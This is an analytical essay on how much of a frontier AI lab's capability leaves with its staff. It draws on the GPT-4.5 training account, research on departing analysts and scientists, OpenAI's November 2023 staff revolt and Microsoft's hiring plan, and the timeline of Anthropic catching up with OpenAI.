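In April 2025 three members of the team behind GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, described its training in a recorded conversation with Sam Altman. They had begun work about a year before the training run and done several large trial runs. They still started the run with problems unsolved, which they said was normal, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes with quotations from the recording.

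In *GPT-4.5*, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes a remark from the conversation that the daily work, once the run was going, was "a lot of watching loss curves". About half the time, something that looked really bad turned out to be fine. A team without that experience might stop the run at every false alarm, which is expensive, or make the worse mistake of learning to ignore alarms.

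One fault crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps, so the team could easily have tolerated it, but they kept looking for the cause. When they voted on the most likely explanation, the correct one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple addition function in PyTorch, the free software that most AI labs use, in code that few other users run. Fixing it also solved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

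Some of what these engineers learned would be useful anywhere, such as the habit of investigating rare crashes, a sense of which fluctuations in a training curve matter, and knowledge of the bug. But they also had to spread the training across several clusters of chips, because no single cluster was large enough, and change how their software tracked the model's state. What they learned from that work is tied to OpenAI's systems. It would help a new employer build something similar, but only once the employer had enough chips to need it.

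Those who stay behind still have the monitoring tools, but they may come to trust them too much. MacKenzie found an example in the pause in American nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, when some senior staff left and designers had to rely on their simulations. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left", one designer told him. When testing resumed, it showed that the simulations had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of the weapons. An AI lab would discover its mistakes much sooner, since it can test a model every day, but it might still waste an expensive run.

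### Five to ten people

In the same conversation, Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, said it would probably take five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*.

The article contrasts this with the "hundreds of people, almost all of OpenAI's effort" who had built GPT-4. In Deciphr AI's notes, Altman says the quoted words about GPT-4.5, which fits the rest of the conversation better. If the notes are right, he was comparing two different tasks, since building the newest model took hundreds of people and rebuilding one from two years earlier would take ten at most.

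Paino had some evidence for his estimate. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's quality, using many of the methods and tools from the GPT-4.5 project, and he said the run had needed far fewer people. But those people used OpenAI's training stack, data and chips, which hundreds of colleagues had spent years putting together and which ten people who left the company would not have.

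The estimate is therefore more encouraging for a company that has lost most of its staff than for the staff who left. If the right ten people stay, the company can probably reproduce its older models and make modest changes to them, but those ten are likely to be among the people with the best offers from elsewhere. Reproducing GPT-4 in 2025 wouldn't have made anyone competitive. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model of its quality had become about sixteen times cheaper for everyone to make in two years.

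Another member of the team, Daniel Selsam, thought that just knowing something can be done is "a huge cheat code", because people then know the search is worth continuing. MacKenzie says much the same about the bomb. But competitors don't have to hire a researcher to learn that a new ability is possible, because they find out when a lab releases a model that has it.

### Knowing what to try next

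Research direction is the hardest thing to put a price on. Axios includes it in what the most sought-after researchers offer beyond papers and code.

Amodei's career is the usual example. By his account, he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to see, in 2019 and 2020, that AI models improve predictably with more compute and data. They measured models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train and forecast that the trend would continue to models costing billions. Most of that group later founded Anthropic. They could take their conviction about where to invest the next billion dollars without copying any files. Much of the field didn't share that conviction at the time, even though OpenAI had published the measurements.

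This is a success story, however, and we hear less often from the researchers who surely left labs with equally strong convictions and were wrong. Even a very good team can't be sure of its direction. GPT-4.5 took about two years and a large part of OpenAI's staff. Its makers said users liked it more than they had expected, but it was very expensive to run, OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers within months, and Lockwood calls it "not very interesting". At about the same time, the industry was getting larger gains from training models to reason step by step.

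Nobody can tell in advance how much of a leader's record was due to judgment rather than luck. If it was mostly luck, the company the leader left has lost less than its managers fear, and the new employer has overpaid.

### Stars who changed banks

Even if this know-how is real, it might not work in a new place. The best-known study of that problem is about stock analysts, whose skills seemed about as portable as any professional's. They worked with public information, a telephone and their own contacts, and many on Wall Street regarded the best of them as free agents.

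Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda tested this in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), using *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual rankings, in which professional investors vote for the best analysts in each industry. The data covered 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The researchers compared stars who changed employers with those who stayed, and noted whether the movers went alone or brought colleagues.

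Star analysts who moved did worse immediately, and the effect lasted at least five years. In an earlier article on the same data, Groysberg, Nanda and a colleague put the average fall in performance at about 20%. The fall was steepest for those who moved alone and those who went to a bank with weaker research. Analysts who moved between banks of similar quality recovered after two years. Those who went to a better bank, or who took teammates along, showed no significant decline.

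Moving may hurt analysts' performance less than the fall suggests. Analysts get their best offers after their best years, and an unusually good year is often followed by a more ordinary one wherever the person works. Comparing them with stars who stayed only partly corrects for this. Analysts who could persuade their teammates to come may also have been better, or better liked, to begin with. Investors vote on the service a bank provides as well as the quality of the analysis, so a star at a smaller bank could lose votes without getting worse at the job.

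Still, the results make it hard to believe that performance depends only on the individual. A researcher who moves alone from a top lab to a weak one will probably perform worse, while twenty who move together to a comparable lab may lose very little. The founders of a new lab fall somewhere between these cases. Bringing their colleagues helps, but they start without a training stack, which is a worse starting point than any bank in the study offered.

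### When colleagues disappear

Economists have also studied how departures affect the colleagues who remain. People often resign from teams that are already in trouble, which makes the effect of their leaving hard to isolate, so several studies use deaths instead.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) tracked more than 5,000 coauthors of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career, and compared them with similar researchers whose star collaborators were still alive. After a star died, the coauthors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover.

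That is a small loss per person, but the average star had nearly fifty coauthors, so the total loss equals the full output of perhaps two to four coauthors, in addition to the star's own. Coauthors who worked on similar topics lost the most. Those in the same building lost no more than those far away, which suggests they missed the star's ideas more than day-to-day help. If AI is similar, a research leader's departure would most hurt those working on the same problem.

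*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, 2018) studied more ordinary colleagues. It used US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to identify about 4,700 inventors who had died before old age. Eight years later, their surviving co-inventors earned 4% less and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations from later patents, than comparable inventors who hadn't lost a colleague. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams that had long worked together, not simply from the death disrupting the firm.

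Splitting up a close AI team would therefore destroy some capability that the team would keep if its members left together.

But deaths usually remove one person at a time, and a walkout removes many. The nearest historical parallel is the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwanted scientists from German universities, which began in 1933. Some departments lost most of their best people within a few years. Allied bombing later destroyed many of the same universities' buildings. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Fabian Waldinger (2016) used both events to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

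When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments normally differ. The drop was a quarter as large when a department lost 10% of its buildings to bombing. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still showed decades later, partly because departments that had lost their best people then made weaker appointments. The decline seems to have come mostly from the scientists who left and the ones the departments then failed to attract, since Waldinger had found in earlier work that those who remained were about as productive as before, even after losing eminent colleagues.

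That seems to conflict with the findings on inventors, probably because Waldinger studied everyone in a department, including many who never worked together, while Jaravel, Petkova and Bell studied people who had. A frontier lab is probably more like the inventors' teams, since hundreds of its staff contribute to the same model.

Losing a dominant figure can even help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Their collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. A lab whose leaders had backed the wrong approach might similarly do better under new leaders, if it could still attract them.

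### How much of this applies to AI labs?

People who leave AI labs probably also do better when they move with close colleagues and to a well-equipped employer, and a lab that loses its best people probably finds it harder to replace them. The percentages are much less useful here because they come from stock research, biology and patents, where people work alone or in small groups. They also cover periods of five years, eight years or several decades, while an AI lab could lose most of its customers by falling behind for a single year.

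Facilities also matter more in AI. A mathematician in 1935 needed a desk and a library, and a bombed chemistry laboratory was much cheaper to replace than a cluster of AI chips. Waldinger's comparison of people and buildings would very likely give a different result for a frontier lab, because even the best researchers can't train a competitive model without compute.

On the other hand, moving may be easier for AI researchers than for weapons designers or laser builders. They use much of the same free software and similar chips wherever they go, and they can test an idea in hours. Nearly everything they do is on a computer, so they could write down much of their know-how if they had the time, which isn't true of a machinist's feel for metal. Most labs started training models of this kind within the last ten years, so a bright newcomer has less to catch up on.

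There is little direct evidence on how well AI researchers work after they change labs. The investment firm SignalFire published figures in 2025, but they cover only whether people stay and where they go. Of employees whom Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier, 80% were still there, against 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The broader studies of AI workers from 2025 and 2026 measure flows between companies or the productivity of whole firms.

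Nobody seems to have followed individual researchers from one frontier lab to another and compared their results before and after, as Groysberg and his colleagues did for analysts. Such a study would be hard to do because the labs now publish few of their methods, hundreds of people share the credit for each model, and researchers are not ranked by an annual vote. Meta's gain in training efficiency after its hiring in 2025 is one of the few quantified results, but Meta was also spending heavily on compute at the time.

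## What would have moved if OpenAI's staff had left in November 2023?

No frontier lab has yet lost nearly its whole staff at once, but OpenAI came close in November 2023. The staff would have left under about the best conditions they could hope for, because they would have gone together to a company that already had a licence to their work and owned the data centres they used.

### The five days

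At about noon on Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed the president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board. Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. Any colleague who wanted to follow them could have a job there.

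On Monday, 20 November, OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and then resigned. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other reports give 745. Either count is about 97% of the company, though the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said it could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

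The board was at first willing to find out whether staff would really quit. By Tuesday night it had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had fired him gave up their seats.

Two of those directors explained their actions in court in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Sutskever said he had feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's offer had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

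### What Microsoft had ready

Court documents from the lawsuit also show how Microsoft prepared, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of them. At 8:25 p.m. on Saturday, about 32 hours after the firing, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. The subsidiary was only a legal shell, with no staff or chips of its own, but people who resigned from OpenAI on Monday would have had a company to join.

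Microsoft calculated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, which Nadella later confirmed in a deposition, according to GeekWire. The money would have matched the employees' pay and the OpenAI equity they had yet to receive. The total comes to about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, and is nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI.

That figure is hard to check. A typical OpenAI offer included about $2 million of equity over four years, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider article, and 770 such packages come to only $1.5 billion. Much of the gap probably comes from senior researchers' much larger stakes and from the rise in OpenAI's value, which had roughly tripled within a year to $86 billion. Microsoft may also have included extra pay to persuade people to join.

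At $25 billion, hiring OpenAI's staff would have been far from free for Microsoft, although Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, a widely read analysis, suggested on the Monday that Microsoft had in effect just acquired OpenAI for nothing. Microsoft could have afforded it, since it had made about $72 billion in profit the year before and equity awards usually pay out over several years.

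Nadella's motive was partly defensive. He testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

### Weights, code and data

While the outcome was still open, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft could continue on its own if OpenAI disappeared, because it had the people, the compute and the data. He was trying to reassure customers who had built on OpenAI's models, so he had a reason to sound confident.

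He was right about the existing models. That Monday, Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centres, wrote in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* (2023) that Microsoft had full rights to the weights of GPT-4, its fine-tuned versions and the image generator DALL-E 3. Microsoft was already running these models for its own customers.

It is less clear whether Microsoft could have used OpenAI's training code and data. Microsoft's licence covered source code as well as weights, according to Stratechery, but Patel and Nishball didn't know whether that gave it direct access to everything OpenAI had used for pretraining and reinforcement learning. All of it was stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but a cloud provider normally has no right to open its customers' files, so hosting the data wouldn't by itself have entitled Microsoft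 to use it.

Microsoft may also have been barred from using OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI on its own. Its original agreement included this restriction. Stratechery understood that the latest contract had dropped it, but when the two companies rewrote their deal in October 2025, they presented Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI alone as new. If the restriction was still in force in 2023, OpenAI's board could have sued as soon as Altman's team began training a successor to GPT-4 with OpenAI's code. However, Microsoft supplied OpenAI's chips and most of its money, so the board might well have settled.

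Nadella's weakest claim was that Microsoft had the people, at least before any of OpenAI's staff joined. At the trial, GeekWire reported, he said Microsoft had handed much of its core development to OpenAI and was "taking a massive dependency" on it. He said Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, so its own AI teams had gone short of computing power. In 2026 he was defending Microsoft against the charge that it controlled OpenAI, which gave him a reason to stress the dependency. Still, his testimony fits better with Microsoft's plan to spend $25 billion on hiring, since a company that already had the people wouldn't plan to spend that much to hire them.

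Microsoft had the right to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra. Twenty well-placed engineers could have learned a lot about how OpenAI trained its models, but they could hardly have replaced several hundred colleagues.

The research direction would have gone with the staff. Patel and Nishball name Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who both resigned that weekend, among the leaders of the work on GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI also had an early mathematical reasoning project, Q*, which later press reports described as the forerunner of o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024. The board would have kept the records of those experiments but had few people left who could judge which were worth continuing.

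### Chips on order

Patel and Nishball reported that one of OpenAI's next training supercomputers, in Arizona, would have more than 75,000 AI chips by mid-2024. Microsoft was buying more than 400,000 chips that year and renting tens of thousands more from other cloud companies. The Arizona total was less than a fifth of what Microsoft was buying. Microsoft could probably have supplied both OpenAI and the new team if it had been willing to give its other products fewer chips.

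Microsoft's contract with OpenAI set minimum sizes for the supercomputers it had to deliver, and Patel and Nishball believed Microsoft was on course to exceed them by a wide margin. If they were right, Microsoft could have given the surplus to Altman's new team without breaking the contract. Patel and Nishball also thought Microsoft's lawyers might take back capacity that OpenAI already had, but they gave no legal grounds for this, and OpenAI would have fought it.

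Most of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was in Azure credits, many of which Microsoft had yet to hand over. If the staff had left, OpenAI would still have had a right to billions of dollars' worth of computing, but it could have spent the credits only with Microsoft, which would have wanted the same chips for OpenAI's former staff. With few researchers left, OpenAI would have had much less use for a training cluster. The chips that ran ChatGPT would have been more useful to it, and Microsoft had little reason to take those away because it was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits.

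OpenAI had also started to design its own AI chips. Patel and Nishball considered that project "effectively dead" without Altman and a few key people.

### ChatGPT's users

ChatGPT, with its name and accounts, would have stayed with the board. Stratechery calls the product OpenAI's trump card and reports that it had over 100 million weekly users and that OpenAI had more than $1 billion in revenue.

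ChatGPT would have been harder to keep running. If everyone who signed the letter threatening to quit had left, 23 people would have remained, and not all of them would have been engineers. Even with its full staff, OpenAI had paused new subscriptions a few days before the board fired Sam Altman because it couldn't meet demand. Microsoft might have lent engineers to keep the service running, but that would have made the board even more dependent on Microsoft.

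Business customers could leave more easily. Those who used OpenAI's models in their own software could buy the same models from Azure. The Irish Times reported that on the Monday, Anthropic and Cohere, another AI company, heard from OpenAI customers who wanted a second supplier. Only one weekend had passed, and OpenAI's service was working normally.

### How long would the team have lost?

Patel and Nishball estimated the delay to the team's work for three cases.

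| Where the team goes | GPT-4's weights | OpenAI's training code and data | Chips | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with full access | Yes | Yes | Microsoft's | Hardly any |
| Microsoft, with limited access | Yes | No | Microsoft's | 4 to 6 months |
| A new start-up | No | No | Whatever it could buy | More than a year |

Patel and Nishball found the short delay in the middle case remarkable and concluded that "Talent is everything". But the people are the same in all three cases, and the delay ranges from almost nothing to over a year depending on what property those people can use, which suggests that talent isn't everything. To support their conclusion, Patel and Nishball would also have needed to estimate how long a company with all the property and few of the people would take to build the next model. They didn't make that estimate, which was the one OpenAI's board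 most needed.

The figures also depend on the core team moving as a group and starting work almost at once. Patel and Nishball wrote on the Monday, when they thought the move had already happened. Microsoft would have had to agree terms with hundreds of people, some of whom were expecting tens of millions of dollars. It would also have had to deal with its own employees, who, according to Best of AI, had been through layoffs and a salary freeze and were angry about the offer. This alone could easily have taken a month or two.

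Their estimate of the delay also depended on an uncertain schedule. They expected the team to build GPT-5 in 2024, but OpenAI kept nearly all its staff in November 2023 and still didn't release a model called GPT-5 until August 2025. If their forecast was wrong by most of a year even though the staff stayed, nobody could have been confident that a walkout would add four to six months.

Patel and Nishball don't show how they arrived at four to six months, but the estimate seems plausible. The team would have had to collect and filter a new body of text, rewrite the training software, and repeat the small experiments that settle the main choices before a big run. They would have worked faster having done it all before, and they could have used GPT-4 itself to sort and label the data. Their biggest difficulty might have been legal. If the licence didn't cover the training code, they would have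 been rewriting OpenAI's property from memory for a company with access to OpenAI's servers, which would have given the board's lawyers ample material for a case.

A start-up would have been delayed mainly by the difficulty of getting chips. Altman and Brockman considered founding a company that weekend, and they could surely have raised the money. But Patel and Nishball thought they would have struggled to get enough compute for a GPT-5-scale model before Anthropic or Google did. The team would also have had to recreate GPT-4 before it had anything to sell. The delay of "more than a year" could therefore have been much longer. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI almost three years earlier, still hadn't overtaken it.

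### Would they really have gone?

The letter was more cautious than most headlines about it. Its signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*.

Two weeks later, Business Insider reported that few of OpenAI's staff had wanted to move to Microsoft. They saw it as slow and bureaucratic, according to the summary in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Wccftech also reported that a former employee called the threat to leave a bluff and that others had felt pressured to sign the letter. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and some doubted that it would.

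Employees also had a lot of money at stake in OpenAI. They were about to sell some of their equity at an $86 billion valuation, but the buyers hadn't yet paid, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. Patel and Nishball thought key employees' stakes were worth over $10 million each. Altman's return would save that money and a move to Microsoft might not, so even employees who hoped to stay had reason to threaten to leave.

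But the same equity could have led staff to leave even if their threat began as a bluff. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter points out that each new signature made the equity of those who stayed less valuable, and so made signing more attractive. The commenter calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by defecting whatever the others do. It looks more like a bank run, because staying is sensible if nearly everyone else stays, but nobody wants to be the last one holding the equity. Once 97% had signed, an employee who privately preferred to stay had good reason to expect the others to go.

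Visas would have slowed some people down. A foreign employee on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor after a job ends, and can start the new job once that employer has filed a petition. Microsoft files thousands of these petitions a year. A start-up that didn't yet exist would have needed time before it could file any, so these employees had a practical reason to prefer Microsoft, whatever they thought of its culture.

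Staff who didn't want to work for Microsoft could also have left OpenAI for a rival. An investor told The Irish Times that rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff that Monday. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match any OpenAI researcher's salary, and the AI start-up Inflection invited them to "come run with us". Some would surely have gone to Google or Anthropic. Scattering among several companies would have been nearly as bad for OpenAI as everyone leaving together. It would have been much worse for the leavers, who would have lost what they could do only as a team, and for Microsoft, which might have paid a lot for a few dozen well-known people.

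A partial exit seems the most likely result if the board had held out. If half the signatories had left, OpenAI would still have had almost 400 people, about as many as at the start of 2023, when it had already trained GPT-4. But Pachocki and Sidor had already resigned, and the researchers with the best offers elsewhere would probably have been the next to leave. OpenAI would have had enough people to build a frontier model but would have lacked many of the researchers it needed, although the board could have recruited replacements.

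### What the board would still have held

After a complete walkout, the board would still have had GPT-4, the code and data, ChatGPT and the credits, but very few people. It is fairly easy to work out how long GPT-4 would have kept its value, because competitors would presumably have released their models when they did.

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in early March 2024, and later that month it overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on blind votes by users. OpenAI regained first place in April with an improved version of GPT-4, and released GPT-4o in May. Without its researchers, it would probably have stayed behind. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, and the largest version did about as well as the original GPT-4 on most public tests. The best model left to the board would therefore have lost its lead about four months after the crisis, and a comparable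 model would have been freely available after eight.

Even those four months overstate the strength of the board's position, because Microsoft could have sold GPT-4 from the first day. OpenAI would have had an advantage over Google and Anthropic, but not over Microsoft, which would have just hired its staff.

ChatGPT would have lasted longer. Microsoft had offered GPT-4 free in its Bing search engine since early 2023, but most people kept using ChatGPT, even though its free version ran on an older and weaker model. So many users would probably have stayed with a weaker model for another year. Subscription revenue might have paid for new researchers, if any good ones had been willing to join a company that almost everyone had just left.

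The quickest way to get a new team was to merge with a lab that had one. The board approached Dario Amodei about a merger with Anthropic during the crisis, and he declined. The merger was the board's best alternative to Microsoft, and it would have combined OpenAI's users and models with people who knew how to build the next model. But Microsoft's 2019 investment had come with approval rights over any merger or dissolution, according to an OpenAI memo cited by GeekWire. If those rights still applied, the board would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge.

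All of this treats OpenAI as a business, but the board's duty was to a nonprofit whose mission was safe AGI that benefits everyone. Shear, the board's choice for chief executive, had said publicly that he wanted AI progress to slow down. The staff complained in their letter that directors had told executives it "would be consistent with the mission" to let the company be destroyed. A board that believed this might have accepted a slower OpenAI with an ageing model.

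Microsoft's offer weakened that case, because the staff could have continued the same work, with the same models and possibly the same code, at a company the board didn't control. According to Luciano-Adams' report, Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. If the staff could only have gone to a start-up, the board could have expected a walkout to delay their work by more than a year, and it would have had a much better reason to defy their threat to leave.

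## How long did the founders of Anthropic take to catch up with OpenAI?

Three years before the board crisis, a much smaller group left OpenAI without a company like Microsoft ready to hire them. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues, and said it expected their new project to focus less on products and more on research. They had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over how to build AI, and they launched Anthropic four weeks after the announcement, according to AFP's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026). That puts the founding at 26 January 2021.

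Anthropic is the clearest case so far of a team that left a frontier lab and caught up with it. This took the founders between ten months and more than five years, depending on what counts as catching up.

### Who left

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (previously OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy), Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah and Jack Clark. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, also lists Ben Mann, and counts 14 people who eventually followed Dario Amodei out of OpenAI. OpenAI had between 120 and 150 employees at the time, so it lost about a tenth of them.

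OpenAI lost a much larger share of the people who had built its language models. Its May 2020 paper on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, had 31 authors, and eight of them went to Anthropic. The eight included Brown, Mann and Dario Amodei, three of the four people the paper credits with the pretraining experiments.

In January 2020 OpenAI had also published the scaling laws, the measurements behind Amodei's conviction that larger models would keep improving. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) points out that four of Anthropic's seven co-founders were among the paper's ten authors. A fifth author, Tom Henighan, also moved to Anthropic. Of the other co-founders, Olah had led the work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and Clark had run policy.

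But OpenAI kept Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Alec Radford, who had led the work on the first two GPT models. It also kept Nick Ryder, the fourth of GPT-3's pretraining experimenters, and Jakub Pachocki, who later led the work on GPT-4. It still had at least one experienced person for nearly every part of the job.

The staff who left OpenAI had no right to GPT-3's weights, training data or code. Microsoft had taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, so the staff couldn't have licensed it from OpenAI either. They also lost the use of a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, which Microsoft had built for OpenAI and announced in May 2020. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI never sued any of them. Much of what they knew about GPT-3 was already public in OpenAI's 75-page paper on the model.

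### From founding to the frontier

Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021. It raised $124 million, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, published in December 2021, was the first public evidence that Anthropic had trained a large model. The largest model in the paper had 52 billion weights, less than a third as many as GPT-3, but Anthropic trained it on more text (400 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives a total of about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or 40% of GPT-3's.

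The paper was about making such a model useful and safe. The researchers found that putting a few sample conversations before a user's question was enough to make a large model behave much like a helpful assistant. They also found that a model learned more from rankings of good and bad answers than from good answers alone.

In April 2022 Anthropic published a second paper, on training a helpful and harmless assistant with human feedback. Hired workers chatted with the 52-billion-weight model and chose the better of two replies. Their choices trained a second model to score replies, and the assistant then learned to produce replies that scored well. OpenAI had made models trained in much the same way its default in January, so here Anthropic was less than three months behind. (Amodei and Brown had helped to invent the method at OpenAI in 2017.)

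Later that month Anthropic raised another $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November.

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. When the public ranking Chatbot Arena opened that spring, users ranked Claude second, behind GPT-4 and ahead of the model used in the free version of ChatGPT. Claude 3 Opus was the first Anthropic model to take first place, displacing GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, for a few weeks in the spring of 2024.

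In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in most of the test results Anthropic published and was especially good at programming, although GPT-4o stayed slightly ahead in Chatbot Arena's overall ranking. Hobart, who had been slow to take Anthropic seriously as a business, writes that these two models suddenly made the company hard to ignore.

| Anthropic's milestone | Date | Months from founding | OpenAI's best public models at the time |
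|---|---|---|---|
| First funding round, $124 million | May 2021 | 4 | GPT-3 |
| Paper with a 52-billion-weight model | December 2021 | 10 | GPT-3 and Codex |
| Paper on a helpful and harmless assistant | April 2022 | 14 | GPT-3 versions trained on human feedback |
| Second funding round, $580 million | April 2022 | 15 | The same |
| First Claude trained | Summer 2022 | About 18 | The same |
| Claude released | March 2023 | 26 | GPT-4, released that day |
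| Claude 3 Opus first on Chatbot Arena | March 2024 | 38 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet released | June 2024 | 41 | GPT-4o |

The best single figure for how long the founders took to catch up with OpenAI is 38 months. Readers who think a few weeks at the top of one ranking is too little to count as catching up might prefer 41 months.

### Why the milestone matters so much

Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether the founders are compared with the model they left behind or with OpenAI's newer ones. If they only had to match the model they left behind, they caught up in little more than a year. The best evidence is a comparison of 30 language models that Stanford researchers published in November 2022. Anthropic's 52-billion-weight assistant, the one from the April paper, ranked third for accuracy, well ahead of the original GPT-3. It trailed only a newer OpenAI model and a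 model from Microsoft and Nvidia with ten times as many weights.

Anthropic took about 14 months to match GPT-3, but by then OpenAI was two generations ahead. Anthropic needed another two years to catch up with OpenAI because OpenAI kept improving.

Release dates can also mislead. Measured by the models each lab had trained, Anthropic was about a generation behind OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and still was the following March, when Claude and GPT-4 both came out. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was testing it in private. Anthropic's founders held Claude back that year because they feared starting a race, according to Singh's profile *Anthropic* in the Indian magazine Open. If they had released it that autumn, it would have appeared before ChatGPT, and many people would probably have wrongly concluded that the founders had overtaken OpenAI in under two years.

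The choice of start date matters almost as much. Claude 3 Opus reached first place 38 months after the founding, but only 23 months after the second funding round and six months after Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. It would be a mistake to apply the 38-month figure to a team that starts with billions of dollars.

Commercial success took longest. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to figures from the filing given in Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*. In late 2023, only months before Anthropic's model took first place, OpenAI was making more than $1 billion a year, at least 24 times as much as Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion. Parekh judges that Anthropic, long second to OpenAI, is now ahead, at least for the time being, so by that standard the founders took more than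 five years to catch up.

### OpenAI without them

OpenAI seems to have stayed productive in the two years after the split. It published DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, in the first week of January 2021. That summer it presented Codex, a model that writes code, and GitHub built its programming assistant Copilot on it. In 2022 OpenAI released the models trained on human feedback in January, a much better DALL-E in April, the speech recogniser Whisper in September and ChatGPT in November. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and no competitor clearly beat it for a year.

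The leavers had helped with some of this work. OpenAI finished DALL-E before they founded Anthropic, and the Codex paper lists Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish as authors. So the first six months or so after the split are poor evidence that OpenAI could do without them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are better evidence, since OpenAI trained both more than a year after they left.

The time between OpenAI's models is one sign of a slowdown. OpenAI took 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 27 months to get from GPT-3 to a trained GPT-4, which it then tested for seven months before release. If the departures had caused the whole difference, they would have delayed OpenAI by a year.

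That seems far too much, however. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said it had spent two years rebuilding its whole training stack and had designed a new supercomputer with Microsoft. It would have needed the bigger machine even if Brown and Mann had stayed, and chips take time to order and install. Perhaps they would have got the new stack working sooner, but there is no way to check. The facts are consistent with a delay of a few months or none.

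The rebuild also limited how useful the leavers' detailed knowledge was to either company. Any quirks they knew in GPT-3's code were in code that OpenAI was about to replace. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-4, they would have had to learn the new system from their old colleagues.

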